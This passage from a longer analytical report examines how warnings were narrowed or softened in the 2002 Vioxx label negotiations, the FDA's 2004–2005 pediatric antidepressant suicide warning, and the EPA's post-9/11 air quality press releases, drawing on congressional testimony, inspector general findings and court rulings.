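| Result from VIGOR | Heart attack risk "five fold higher" on Vioxx, 0.5% against 0.1% | Risk of a serious clotting event "significantly higher", 45 patients against 19 |
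| Evidence at 25 mg, the usual long-term dose | A smaller, shorter study consistent with VIGOR | Two placebo studies with fewer events on Vioxx, 21 against 35 |
| Interpretation | None offered | The significance of the findings "is unknown" |

Both texts added that nobody had carried out the studies needed to compare Vioxx properly with other painkillers.

The placebo studies had the strongest case for inclusion on the label. A doctor considering a 25 mg prescription in 2002 had reason to want them, because they covered 2,142 elderly people at the dose most patients took and compared Vioxx with placebo, which VIGOR did not. The label's paragraph on the studies also reported eight cardiovascular deaths on Vioxx and three on placebo. Singh complained to the Senate that it left out the total death rate, which he put at almost twice as high on Vioxx.

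The other changes are harder to defend on the evidence. VIGOR's heart attack figures had not changed since October, but the Precautions paragraph no longer mentioned heart attacks. It gave the total for all serious clotting events. Because strokes were almost equal in the two groups, this total made the risk look about two and a half times as high rather than five times. Readers could still find the heart attack counts under "Clinical Studies", along with the numbers behind the missing curve, listed as events at four, eight and ten and a half months. The paragraph also dropped the advice to be careful with patients who had high blood pressure or heart failure, and the label did not mention the smaller 25 mg study that agreed with VIGOR.

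The label presented the stomach results from the same trial more favorably. The ulcer warning stayed under Warnings, but Merck got a sentence added to it stating that the stomach risk was significantly lower than with naproxen. The table of stomach events had a column for relative risk, but the two tables of heart events did not, so readers had to calculate it themselves.

Some of these changes narrowed the risk statement and moved it without new evidence to justify it, which counts as weakening in the sense used here. The new label was still stronger than the old one, which had no information from VIGOR, and it added that patients should not take 50 mg a day long term. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) described the 2002 text as reflecting the data available at the time. At a press conference on 12 April 2002, Merck emphasized the reassuring placebo data. Pharmaceutical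 Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* reported the company's suggestion that these data tempered the new precaution.

Sandra Kweder, acting director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, which approves drugs and controls their labels, later defended the placement. She said it was very difficult to decide whether a risk was a warning or a precaution, and that the FDA was about to merge the two headings for that reason. Merck's executives fought over the distinction for months, and Scolnick thought it would take a miracle to win, though the difference may well mean little to a busy doctor.

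### What the sales force told doctors

Merck had more than 3,000 sales representatives visiting doctors about Vioxx. In April 2000, a month after the VIGOR results came out, it gave them a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card. The card left out VIGOR and pooled the studies done before approval, the same kind of evidence the FDA would refuse to put on the label. By the card's figures, patients on older painkillers died at 11 times the rate of patients on Vioxx, and died from heart attacks and strokes at eight times the rate. Fewer than 300 people in those studies had taken 50 mg of Vioxx for more than six months. An FDA medical reviewer told Waxman's staff that the studies' relevance to heart safety was "nonexistent".

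The day after the advisory committee voted to inform doctors, Merck sent its representatives a bulletin forbidding them to raise either the committee's meeting or VIGOR. If a doctor asked about the trial, they were to answer that they could not discuss it because it was not on the label. The long negotiation over the label therefore also gave Merck a reason to keep its sales staff silent, although Waxman points out that FDA rules allow companies to talk about a safety risk that is not yet on the label. When the *New York Times* wrote about the heart risk in May 2001, representatives were to read out the cardiovascular death rates from the card: 0.1 for Vioxx, 0.8 for the older drugs and 0 for placebo.

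The FDA objected to Merck's promotion of Vioxx before it had agreed on a label. In September 2001 it sent Merck a warning letter accusing the company of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR (quoted in BioCentury, *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion*, 2001). The agency told Merck to write to doctors, and called a press release on the drug's "favorable" heart safety "simply incomprehensible". Merck replied that some of the promotional talks in question had broken company policy, and it stopped using the speaker who gave them.

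After the label changed in April 2002, Merck's representatives could use it to answer questions about heart risk in a new way. In September 2003 Merck told them that if a doctor asked about a Merck-funded study linking Vioxx to more heart attacks, they should point to the label's statement that the significance of the cardiovascular findings was unknown. Waxman received no comparable files from other companies, so he could not tell whether Merck's conduct was unusual.

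### David Graham's testimony

The FDA was running its own study. David Graham, associate director for science in its Office of Drug Safety, spent nearly three years working with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente to compare Vioxx with Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug made by Pfizer, using patient records. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004) includes Graham's written statement of the results. The risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on Vioxx as on Celebrex at high doses and 1.5 times as high at lower doses.

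Graham wanted to present the findings at a conference in August 2004 and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. According to his Senate testimony of 18 November 2004, published in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), a manager in his own office recommended barring him from presenting. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he change his conclusions because the FDA was not considering a warning against the high dose. Graham said he changed them "to a fair degree" because he believed that otherwise nobody would see the data. He was anxious enough about the change to phone four colleagues around the country and compare the two wordings with them. He also testified that a senior manager in his office called the study a "scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

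Pressure from inside the FDA weakened Graham's text, as Merck's objections had weakened the label. His finding contradicted a position the Office of New Drugs already held. Graham argued that the FDA normally responded this way because the people who approve a drug also decide whether anything is wrong with it.

Kweder told the committee that this was "not the FDA I know". She said that scientists always disagree and that the two offices had worked closely together on Vioxx. She also said that the Kaiser study had confirmed VIGOR but had not settled the question at lower doses, where it had found a similar risk for two older painkillers. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, made a related point about studies based on patient records. For years, such studies had suggested that hormone replacement protected women's hearts, and randomised trials then showed the opposite. He said Graham's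 study had played no part in the withdrawal.

The evening before the hearing, the FDA's acting head issued comments about Graham, and the next day's newspapers reported that the agency considered him a maverick who had not followed its protocols. Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, called this an attempt to intimidate a witness and quoted Graham's supervisor, who had described the work as "an excellent study". The study did raise fair questions, because one of Graham's co-authors had been a paid consultant to Pfizer. Graham said that he had not known this when he recruited the co-author and that the study's safeguards would have prevented any bias.

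Graham's largest and least certain numbers for the committee were his estimates that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He calculated them by applying the excess risk in Merck's trials to everyone who had taken the drug. Kweder objected that the numbers came from a mathematical model. She also said that death rates in the two arms of VIGOR were equal. Li counted 22 deaths in one arm and 15 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

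Gilmartin's main defence was that, before September 2004, no randomised trial had shown a higher risk on Vioxx than on a placebo or on any painkiller other than naproxen. APPROVe, the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, tested 25 mg against a placebo in people who had had bowel polyps. It found roughly twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx, with the difference emerging after 18 months. Merck told the FDA within four days of receiving the result. Gilmartin added that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day of the withdrawal. Kweder agreed that Merck had acted responsibly, but conceded that the label change had taken much longer than the usual few months.

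Merck's board then commissioned an inquiry from John Martin, a former federal judge. His September 2006 report cleared senior executives, concluding that they had acted in good faith. Martin had access to staff and files that outsiders lacked, but he was working for the company he was judging. His conclusion concerns what Merck's managers believed, and a company that sincerely believes in a drug can still weaken its label. That belief may even make it resist a warning harder.

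### The 2007 power to order a label change

The FDA blamed the delay partly on the limits of its authority. It could propose wording to a manufacturer but could not dictate it. If the company refused, the agency could start proceedings to withdraw the drug or go to court, and both were slow and drastic ways to win an argument about a paragraph. In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress gave it a quicker route. Section 505(o)(4) of the main drug statute now sets these steps:

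| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The FDA decides that new safety information belongs on the label and notifies the company | "Promptly" |
| The company submits new wording, or explains why it thinks no change is needed | 30 days from the notice |
| If the FDA disagrees, the two sides discuss the text | 30 days from the company's response, unless the FDA extends the talks |
| The FDA may order the wording it considers appropriate | 15 days from the end of the talks |
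| The company may appeal within the agency | 5 days from the order |
| Otherwise, the company submits the ordered text | 15 days from the order |

The whole sequence takes at most 90 days without an extension or an appeal, and the FDA can shorten it if public health requires. A company that ignores an order faces fines of up to $10 million in a single proceeding.

If these rules had applied to Vioxx, and the October 2001 proposal had counted as the notice, Merck would have had to submit the FDA's text by mid-January 2002, about three months before the actual label. The FDA could also have insisted on the Warnings heading, the fivefold figure and the curve. However, the Act's first deadline runs only from the notice, so the Act would have shortened the six months of bargaining but not the nearly 16 months between Merck's submission and the FDA's proposal.

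Once the FDA decides a label must change, the new wording now tends to follow within a few months, but the evidence can still take years. In October 2010 the agency told Merck and other makers of a class of osteoporosis drugs to warn about unusual fractures of the thigh bone, and it approved the new labels the following January. In April 2025 it required Pfizer and Moderna to extend the warnings about heart inflammation on their COVID-19 vaccines, and the new text was ready in June. In July 2025 it demanded stronger information on the long-term risks of opioid painkillers and gave companies 30 days to respond. That demand drew on studies the agency had required about a decade earlier.

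We cannot tell from these cases what happens when a company never agrees to a warning, because the manufacturers of the osteoporosis drugs and the vaccines accepted a text. The power to impose a warning also creates a risk that the agency will impose an exaggerated one, and the company's first appeal goes to the agency itself.

Congress also left the manufacturer responsible for its label. Under FDA rules, a company can generally strengthen a warning before getting the agency's approval, so Merck did not have to finish negotiating the text before telling doctors more. The Supreme Court relied on that rule in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), which held that FDA approval of a label does not normally protect a drug company from a lawsuit for failing to warn. By contrast, the wording Congress chose in 1969 had given cigarette companies much of that protection.

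Graham told the Senate that the stronger wording on the 2002 label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed high-dose Vioxx. He thought a boxed warning, like the one the FDA had just announced for antidepressants, would have drawn attention to the heart risk and ended Merck's advertising to consumers. Congress did not adopt his main proposal, an independent office for drug safety, although Kweder had told senators that she had no objection to one. The safety staff stayed in the same centre as the officials who approve new drugs.

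## The suicide warning on antidepressants for children, 2003 to 2005

A dispute inside the FDA had delayed the boxed warning that Graham cited to the Senate as an example. As with Vioxx, a reviewer in the Office of Drug Safety found a risk, and the officials who approve drugs thought the finding was premature. This time they also argued that publishing it could harm patients, because children with severe depression might stop taking a drug that was helping them. The case raises the question of how far the fear of over-warning can justify withholding or softening a disclosure.

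### Mosholder's analysis

Most of the drugs involved were selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Paxil, Prozac and Zoloft. Andrew Mosholder, a child psychiatrist who reviewed drugs for the FDA, noticed that records of Paxil's trials in children listed some suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. The FDA asked the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, for details. In May 2003 the company reported that such events were more common on Paxil than on placebo. Mosholder described what followed in testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2004, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005).

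The FDA had already seen a hint of the risk in 1996, when another reviewer, James Knudsen, calculated that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were five times as frequent in children taking Zoloft for obsessive compulsive disorder as in adults taking it for the same condition. The group was small, and four of the six children affected were also depressed. Knudsen wrote to the manufacturer, Pfizer, for an explanation. Eight years later the FDA could not find the letter in its files and had to get a copy from Pfizer.

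In June 2003 Russell Katz, who headed the division that approves psychiatric drugs, asked Mosholder to find out whether other antidepressants had the same problem as Paxil. The FDA then told the manufacturers of eight other drugs to repeat GlaxoSmithKline's search by scanning their trial records for word fragments such as "suic", "overdos", "cut" and "hang", and discarding false hits such as "acute". Staff who did not know which treatment a child had received would then decide which events were related to suicide.

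Mosholder (2004), in *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs*, combined the results of 22 short trials with 4,250 children and adolescents. Suicide-related events occurred in 74 of the 2,298 patients on a drug (3.2%) and 34 of the 1,952 on placebo (1.7%). None of the patients died by suicide. In the depression trials, the rate of suicide-related events on the drugs was 1.8 times the rate on placebo, and the data were compatible with ratios from 1.2 to 2.8. For serious events, which were mostly life-threatening or put the child in hospital, the ratio was 1.9. Mosholder estimated one extra serious event for every 12 patient-years of treatment.

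The memo recommended discouraging doctors from giving depressed children any of these drugs except Prozac, without waiting for further analysis to be completed. Prozac was the only one the FDA had approved for depression in children. Its relative risk also looked the most favourable, at 0.9, although the uncertainty range was 0.3 to 2.3.

### Why the FDA took the analysis off the agenda

Mosholder finished a first draft in December 2003, and a draft agenda for the advisory committee meeting of 2 February 2004 gave his presentation 45 minutes. On 6 January Katz called him to say that someone else would present the trial data, because Mosholder's view of them differed from the division's.

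The division did not trust the companies' classification of the events. The companies had interpreted the FDA's instructions differently, and at least one had not kept its staff blind to the treatment. Some counted almost everything the search found as a suicide attempt, including a girl slapping herself in the face and children swallowing a few pills in front of their parents. The division had therefore arranged for Columbia University to convene a panel of specialists who would reclassify every event without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

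Mosholder had tried to address this problem by focusing on serious events, which excluded the face-slapping case. He also argued in the memo that random classification errors would blur the difference between drug and placebo, and so were more likely to hide a risk than to create one. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, gave the subcommittee a good answer to this. If the drugs made children agitated or hostile, and investigators recorded that as suicidal behaviour, the errors would occur mostly in the drug group and could produce a false alarm. The questionnaires investigators had used to ask patients about suicidal thoughts showed no increase.

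The agency's other reason, which it gave the House committee in April 2004, was that the presentation could have looked like an official finding and that patients who were benefiting might have stopped treatment.

*Drug report barred by FDA* (Waters, 2004) made the decision public in the *San Francisco Chronicle* the day before the meeting. Mosholder did speak at the meeting, but about reports that doctors and patients had sent in after the drugs were approved. A supervisor had told Mosholder to prepare brief remarks on the trial analysis in case a committee member asked, and nobody did. But another official showed the committee data with an excess of suicidal events and explained the agency's doubts, and Katz mentioned that some reviewers considered the link established. A month later, two agents from the FDA's internal affairs office interviewed Mosholder about the leak, and Mosholder denied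 being the source.

Mosholder's managers agreed with only part of the memo. Anne Trontell, deputy director of the Office of Drug Safety, offered alternative wording that would have advised caution without favouring Prozac. Mosholder declined it, so the managers left the memo unchanged and attached their objections. Trontell (2004), in *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum*, pointed out that investigators had not questioned children systematically about self-harm during the trials, and that Prozac's apparent safety could be due to chance. The managers still agreed with Mosholder that the public, including doctors, patients and parents, should hear about the possible risk.

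### The second analysis

The Columbia panel finished in July 2004, and Tarek Hammad, a colleague of Katz's, analysed its results. The table compares the two analyses.

| | Mosholder's analysis, February 2004 | Analysis behind the boxed warning, autumn 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 22 | 24 |
| Patients | 4,250 | More than 4,400 |
| Who classified the events | The manufacturers | Columbia's panel, blind to treatment |
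| Patients with an event, drug against placebo | 3.2% against 1.7% | 4% against 2% |
| Relative risk | 1.8 in trials for depression | 1.95 across the trials |

*Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* quotes the FDA's published result as 1.95, with a range of 1.28 to 2.98. Temple and his colleague Thomas Laughren told the House subcommittee that the new classification had left the overall result much the same.

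It was reasonable to ask whether the events were real, and the panel's answer made the finding more credible. The second analysis also undermined part of Mosholder's advice. In a new trial in depressed adolescents, Prozac relieved depression, but more suicidal events occurred on Prozac than on placebo. Mosholder recalled the relative risk as between 4 and 5. Trontell had been right that the earlier data could not show that Prozac was safer.

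It was therefore defensible for the FDA to wait for the panel before rewriting the labels, but much less so to keep Mosholder's conclusion from the committee. An advisory committee exists to weigh disputed evidence, and Mosholder could have presented the analysis alongside the division's objections to it. The fear that patients would stop treatment had no bearing on whether the analysis was correct. In March 2004 the FDA advised doctors to watch patients closely, but added that it had not concluded that the drugs cause suicidality. The advisory gave readers less reason for concern than the agency's own reviewer thought the evidence warranted, and the FDA did not publicly accept the finding until September.

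Others had acted faster on similar evidence. In August 2003 Wyeth, the manufacturer of Effexor, strengthened the drug's label and told doctors that it did not recommend Effexor for children. In December the British regulator advised against every SSRI except Prozac for depressed patients under 18.

On 14 September 2004 the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning on all antidepressants. They did not want the agency to ban the drugs for children, because some patients might benefit.

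### The October text and the January text

In October 2004 the FDA sent manufacturers its *Labeling Change Request Letter for Antidepressant Medications*, which contained the wording it wanted. It issued a revised version, *Class Suicidality Labeling Language for Antidepressants*, dated 26 January 2005.

| | October 2004 | January 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the box | Antidepressants "increase the risk" of suicidal thinking and behaviour | Antidepressants "increased the risk" of these "in short-term studies" |
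| Causation, under Warnings | "A causal role for antidepressants in inducing suicidality has been established" in children | Sentence removed and replaced with the new first sentence of the box |
| Figures in the box | 4% against 2%, no suicides | The same |
| Weekly contact with the patient in the first four weeks | What doctors should "ideally" do | What they would "generally" do |

The FDA removed a sentence on causation from the longer Warnings section, which fewer people read. The sentence had never been in the boxed warning. The Pink Sheet's *Revised Antidepressant Labeling Drops Language On Suicide Causality* (2005) reported the change and said that the agency had restarted the compliance period for companies. The October letter had given them 30 days, though the FDA could not yet order a label change.

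It is still unclear who asked for the removal. An FDA spokesperson, quoted in Family Practice News' *Suicide Causality Excluded From Antidepressant Labeling*, attributed the removal to "several groups and individuals" who thought the sentence was too broad and open to misinterpretation. The spokesperson did not name them, so readers could not tell whether they included drug companies.

There is a scientific case for the original sentence, because random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike apart from the treatment. A difference too large for chance is therefore evidence that the treatment caused it, and companies use the same reasoning to prove that a drug works. But the sentence left out that the trials had lasted only 4 to 16 weeks and that results varied between drugs. A hurried reader could also have taken "suicidality" to mean suicide, though nobody in the trials had died by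 suicide. The revised sentence is still causal, since "increased the risk" means that the drug caused the increase, but it limits the claim to what the trials tested.

Richard Gorman, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' committee on drugs, thought doctors would get almost the same information from the two versions. A reader of either would learn that the risk had doubled from 2% to 4%, so the January text was at most slightly weaker and is easier to defend as a correction. The FDA's procedure was worse than the revised text, because the agency cited no new evidence and did not identify the people it had listened to.

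### Did the warning do more harm than good?

The best argument against a stronger warning is that depression itself leads to suicide. The trials had found an increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour but no deaths. If a frightening boxed warning kept depressed teenagers away from treatment, it could lead to deaths while preventing events that were mostly not fatal. When the labels changed, Adelaide Robb, a psychiatrist at a children's hospital in Washington, predicted that the box would drive people away from effective treatment. Gorman disagreed, expecting doctors to prescribe less in borderline cases but keep treating major depression.

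The harm from a fall in prescribing depends on how well the drugs work, and in children the evidence was poor. The FDA had reviewed 15 trials of seven drugs for childhood depression and found convincing evidence of benefit only for Prozac, which the boxed warning also covered. The agency warned against reading too much into the failures, since about half of well-designed trials of approved antidepressants in adults fail too.

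*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and kept the 11 whose designs met its criteria for reducing bias. Because nobody can randomly assign a country to receive a warning, these quasi-experimental studies compared what happened after the warnings with what would be expected from earlier trends. Several found significant reductions in mental health care, the opposite of what the FDA wanted. These reductions were followed by marked increases in suicide deaths and in poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the review used as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

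The FDA had meant the warnings to make doctors monitor patients more closely. Only one of the 11 studies measured monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase. The review urged caution about that result because the research was so scarce, as HMP Global Learning Network noted. In a statement quoted by Patient Care Online (2024), Stephen Soumerai argued that such consistent findings of harm over 14 years of research could not be a coincidence. The statement recommended that the FDA move the boxed text to the routine warnings or consider removing it altogether.

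Critics have mainly questioned whether fewer prescriptions led to more deaths. A widely cited study by Gibbons and colleagues linked a 22% fall in SSRI prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* rejects that link. The Gibbons study was ecological, meaning it compared totals for whole populations, so it could not show whether the young people who died were the ones who had gone without a drug. Poisonings are also an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, because they omit attempts by other methods and can include accidents.

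Spielmans and colleagues (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reviewed the evidence for unintended harm and concluded that the boxed warning was justified. Goodman and Storch (2020) praised the review in a commentary but noted that its data were also mostly correlational. Wayne Goodman had chaired the FDA's psychiatric drugs committee when it voted for the box. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults*, which questions the warning, describes two patients whose refusal to take antidepressants may have increased their risk, but individual cases are even weaker evidence than correlational data.

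Soumerai's evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of totals because it comes from several studies chosen for their designs. It makes harm from the warnings a serious possibility, though other changes in the same years could also explain the results. It does not contradict the trials, because a drug may raise the risk of suicidal thoughts in its first weeks while a badly received warning about it raises the number of suicides.

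Kaur and Memon (2025), in *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs), Childhood and Adolescent Depression, and Suicidality*, reviewed eight studies published since the warning, and the observational ones found a small but measurable increase in suicidality. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, concluded that the drugs appear protective overall in adults and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. They also quoted the US health secretary telling Congress that the box warns of "suicidal, homicidal behavior". Neither the 2004 nor the 2005 box mentions homicide, so a warning can also become stronger when people repeat it.

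### Softening a text to avoid over-warning

Even if Soumerai is right, the findings do little to justify the FDA's handling of Mosholder's analysis. In January 2004 officials were only predicting how patients would react, and the agency had already announced in October 2003 that preliminary data suggested an excess of suicidal events. The later falls in treatment also cannot justify removing the sentence on causation. The FDA had replaced it before manufacturers began using the new labels, and the harms Soumerai describes followed warnings without it. Those harms are evidence against the boxed warning, or the publicity around it, rather than against telling doctors what the trials found.

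Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced on 15 October that it would make its warning more prominent by adding a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts to the leaflets in antidepressant packets. It said the aim was "not to discourage use" (MHRA, 2026). According to MHRA's *Antidepressants*, the new text tells patients to ask someone they trust to read the leaflet and never to stop the medicine suddenly without consulting a health professional. A focus group of patients helped finalise the wording, and the agency plans to use medical records to study the warning's effect. If that study finds that patients are avoiding treatment, the MHRA will have better grounds for changing the text than the FDA had in 2004.

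A warning can be revised to reassure readers without hiding the risk. When the FDA revised its boxed warning in 2007, it added that depression itself increases the risk of suicide and that short-term studies had found no increase in suicidality among adults over 24 taking antidepressants. These additions could reassure frightened readers, and they also gave doctors more information.

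## Air quality statements after the World Trade Center collapse, 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA needed outside approval for what it told New Yorkers about their air. It got this approval through the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which coordinates federal environmental policy. In the antidepressant dispute, by contrast, FDA managers edited and withheld their own colleagues' work.

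The World Trade Center's two towers collapsed within two hours of the attack and covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. The dust blew into offices, schools and homes. One of the towers had asbestos fireproofing up to about the 40th floor. Asbestos can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, years after a person inhales it. Pulverised concrete made the dust alkaline, and it reportedly burned people's airways. The ruins burned until 19 December and gave off fine particles, metals, dioxin and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. People could inhale the dust and smoke outdoors, or breathe in settled dust weeks later when they swept a floor.

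### Clearance through the White House

The fullest account of the editing is the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003). On 12 September 2001 the chief of staff to the EPA's deputy administrator emailed senior colleagues, telling them to clear all media statements through the National Security Council. One official at the White House Council on Environmental Quality handled the clearance. The head of the EPA's communications office said that for three to four weeks she could not issue a press release without that official's approval.

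Having one office approve what several agencies tell the public has a sensible purpose. The agencies testing air and dust in New York used different methods and units, so uncoordinated statements could easily have contradicted one another. But this system left few records. The investigators found only one CEQ email and drafts of only two of the six releases issued between 12 September and 3 October. CEQ officials refused to meet them, and a White House lawyer cited "institutional concerns".

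The table sets the two surviving drafts beside the published releases. OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator.

| Release and subject | Draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September, headline | "Testing Terrorized Sites For Environmental Hazards" | "Reassures Public About Environmental Hazards" |
| 13 September, asbestos | "even at low levels, EPA considers asbestos hazardous in this situation" | Short, low-level exposure "is unlikely to cause significant health effects" |
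| 16 September, dust on Water Street, in the financial district | Samples "show higher levels of asbestos" | Outdoor air meets OSHA standards and "is not a cause for public concern" |
| 16 September, seven dust samples | 2.1% to 3.3% asbestos, with 1% as the definition of asbestos-containing material | The same figures, described as "small percentages" and "slightly above" the 1% trigger |
| 16 September, who should be concerned | Clean-up workers, and people returning to offices on or near Water Street the next day | Nothing |
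| 16 September, going back to work | Nothing | A quotation from OSHA's head, John Henshaw, that it was "safe for New Yorkers to go back to work" in the financial district |

The EPA accepted every change the CEQ official suggested to the 16 September draft. The official's notes included an instruction to insert the Henshaw quotation "somewhere around here". Nobody knows who rewrote the 13 September release, and the head of communications did not remember seeing its draft.

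Her memory is the only evidence for two further omissions. She said that a release had included the EPA's position that residents should hire professional asbestos cleaners, and that the CEQ official took it out. She also said that she had considered using a fact sheet on the danger of fine particles to "sensitive populations", but the official discouraged her, saying that information about health effects should come from New York.

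### What the EPA's tests had found

The table counts the asbestos results from samples the EPA had taken in time for each release. An air sample counts as high if it exceeded the limit for reopening a school after asbestos removal, which was 70 asbestos structures per square millimetre of filter.

| Release | Dust samples above 1% asbestos | High air samples, Lower Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 1 of 16 | No usable results |
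| 16 September | 14 of 57 | 2 of 9, with 7 more unreadable |
| 18 September | 19 of 75 | 3 of 35, with 24 more unreadable |

The filters had collected so much dust that the laboratory could not read many of them. Thirteen of the high dust results and both of the first high air results reached EPA managers on 16 September, the date of the second release, so they may have arrived too late to be used in it.

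On 18 September the EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that New Yorkers' air was "safe to breathe". The EPA did not yet have air results for cadmium or chromium, which came on 20 September, or for dioxin and PCBs, which came on 28 September. It did not begin sampling fine particles until 21 September. These gaps were a reason not to call the air safe, although they were understandable. The police had restricted access to the site, Lower Manhattan had lost electricity, and the agency had evacuated its regional office half a mile from the site.

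Both asbestos benchmarks were based on limits of measurement, not on health risk. The school limit was the amount of asbestos that contaminated blank filters in 1987, and 1% was the smallest share a standard microscope method could detect in a material. On 19 September an EPA branch chief wrote in an email that 1% "is not a safe level of asbestos". The agency had held since 1986 that no level of exposure was safe.

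EPA officials later told the investigators that "safe" had referred only to asbestos, outdoor air, long-term effects and healthy adults outside the disaster site. The releases made clear only that clean-up workers should take precautions. A parent with an asthmatic child and a dusty flat could not have known from them that the assurance did not cover the child or the air indoors.

### Why the officials changed the text

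No EPA official claimed the early releases as their own. The agency's chief of staff told the investigators that the EPA and the White House owned the releases jointly and that the White House gave final approval. She said that national security concerns and the desire to reopen Wall Street had also influenced the releases. The head of communications said of the 16 September release, "I did not feel like it was my press release."

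CEQ's chairman, James Connaughton, said the White House had been making sure that the information was accurate (*White House influenced EPA post-9/11 air quality reports*, Southeast Missourian). In *Details Emerge on Post-9/11 Clash Between White House and E.P.A*, a *New York Times* report, Lee (2003) described the effect of the edits as "less alarming and more reassuring" and reported that newly released documents suggested more friction between the two offices than the inspector general had described.

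Republican staff working for Senator James Inhofe wrote the most detailed defence of the edits, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Report on the Oversight Investigation of the EPA's Response* (2003). They pointed out that officials expected further attacks and had to decide quickly. The president had asked CEQ to coordinate health information between the EPA and OSHA, and the edits followed OSHA's asbestos standard, which the staff considered the only one applicable to the site. An OSHA official compared the drafts with the published releases and judged the published wording clearer about the real risk in every case. The only OSHA official the staff interviewed was Henshaw, whose reassurance CEQ had inserted into a release.

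The staff's argument was reasonable for office workers, because OSHA's standards exist to protect people at work. But the standards assume an eight-hour day, so they do not suit people who live with the dust. The drafted warning was about dust, while the published reply was about air, and air samples that met a standard on 13 September could not show what would happen when somebody vacuumed an office carpet. The staff also complained that the inspector general had not interviewed OSHA, although the inspector general's list of interviews includes OSHA officials.

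Marianne Horinko, the EPA's acting administrator in 2003, argued that the agency's Office of Inspector General had paid too much attention to press releases. She noted that officials had also spoken at public meetings and on television, and that the agency had put its test results on its website. She said that Whitman's statement had answered public fears about asbestos, and that coordinating with the White House in a disaster was normal. She acknowledged mistakes. The office agreed that the agency had not concealed data, but replied that nearly all news media receive the releases, and that the sentence before "safe to breathe" had mentioned "other harmful substances" as well as asbestos.

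Adding the OSHA air results to the 16 September release was legitimate, because they were real evidence that the draft lacked. Two other edits weakened the release. One removed the warning to people about to return to Water Street, although the dust results behind it were still valid and no surviving record gives a reason for dropping it. The other described 3.3% as "slightly above" a 1% threshold. The 13 September edit is harder to judge. Many experts would accept that a brief, low exposure to asbestos carries little risk, but the draft stated the agency's long-standing position and the published text departed from it without explanation. No draft of the 18 September release survives, so the statement that the air was safe may have been the EPA's own overconfidence.

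### The inspector general and the courts

The inspector general, Nikki Tinsley, concluded in August 2003 that the EPA did not have enough data to call the air safe, and that CEQ had persuaded the agency to add reassurances and delete cautions. Her report recommended that the EPA check future statements against the evidence and acknowledge outside participation in its releases. She praised the staff's "commendable job" in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Statement of Nikki L. Tinsley* (2003). She was blunter on NBC News, saying that an early release was "surely not telling all of the truth", according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Senior EPA Specialists Comment Today on Deletions of Warnings About 9/11 Toxins*.

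The EPA agreed with most of the recommendations but rejected those for a wider indoor clean-up. It later set up an expert panel on the remaining indoor dust and disbanded it after 20 months, according to American City & County's *Critics*, which gives the view of campaigners who wanted more testing. Disputes over edits at the agency continued, and two decades later its reviews of new chemicals drew similar complaints.

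Residents, students and office workers sued the EPA and Whitman over the reassurances in 2004. In February 2006 Judge Deborah Batts refused to give Whitman immunity, and JURIST's *Federal judge slams former EPA head over post-9/11 air quality statements* (2006) reported that she had found Whitman's statements "deliberate and misleading". But Batts was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Four days later another judge in the same court dismissed a suit by five people who had worked at the site. They alleged that they had worked without the respirators they needed because officials had knowingly given false assurances (Second Circuit, *Lombardi v. Whitman*, 2007).

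Both cases depended on a constitutional rule that officials are liable only for conduct that "shocks the conscience". The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the site workers' suit in 2007. It reasoned that officials in a disaster must balance competing duties, so they would be liable only if they intended harm, not if they were deliberately indifferent to the danger (FindLaw, *Lombardi v. Whitman*, 2007). In April 2008 the court ordered the dismissal of the residents' claims against Whitman and the EPA (ELR, *Benzman v. Whitman*, 2008). No trial examined what the officials knew when they approved the releases.

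### Which harm better statements could have prevented

The EPA issued its first press release two days after the collapse, too late to protect the people caught in the dust cloud. In a study that the inspector general cited, David Prezant and colleagues (2002) found that 8% of firefighters present at the collapse developed a cough severe enough to require at least four weeks of medical leave, compared with 3% of those who arrived in the next two days and 1% of those who arrived between the third and seventh days.

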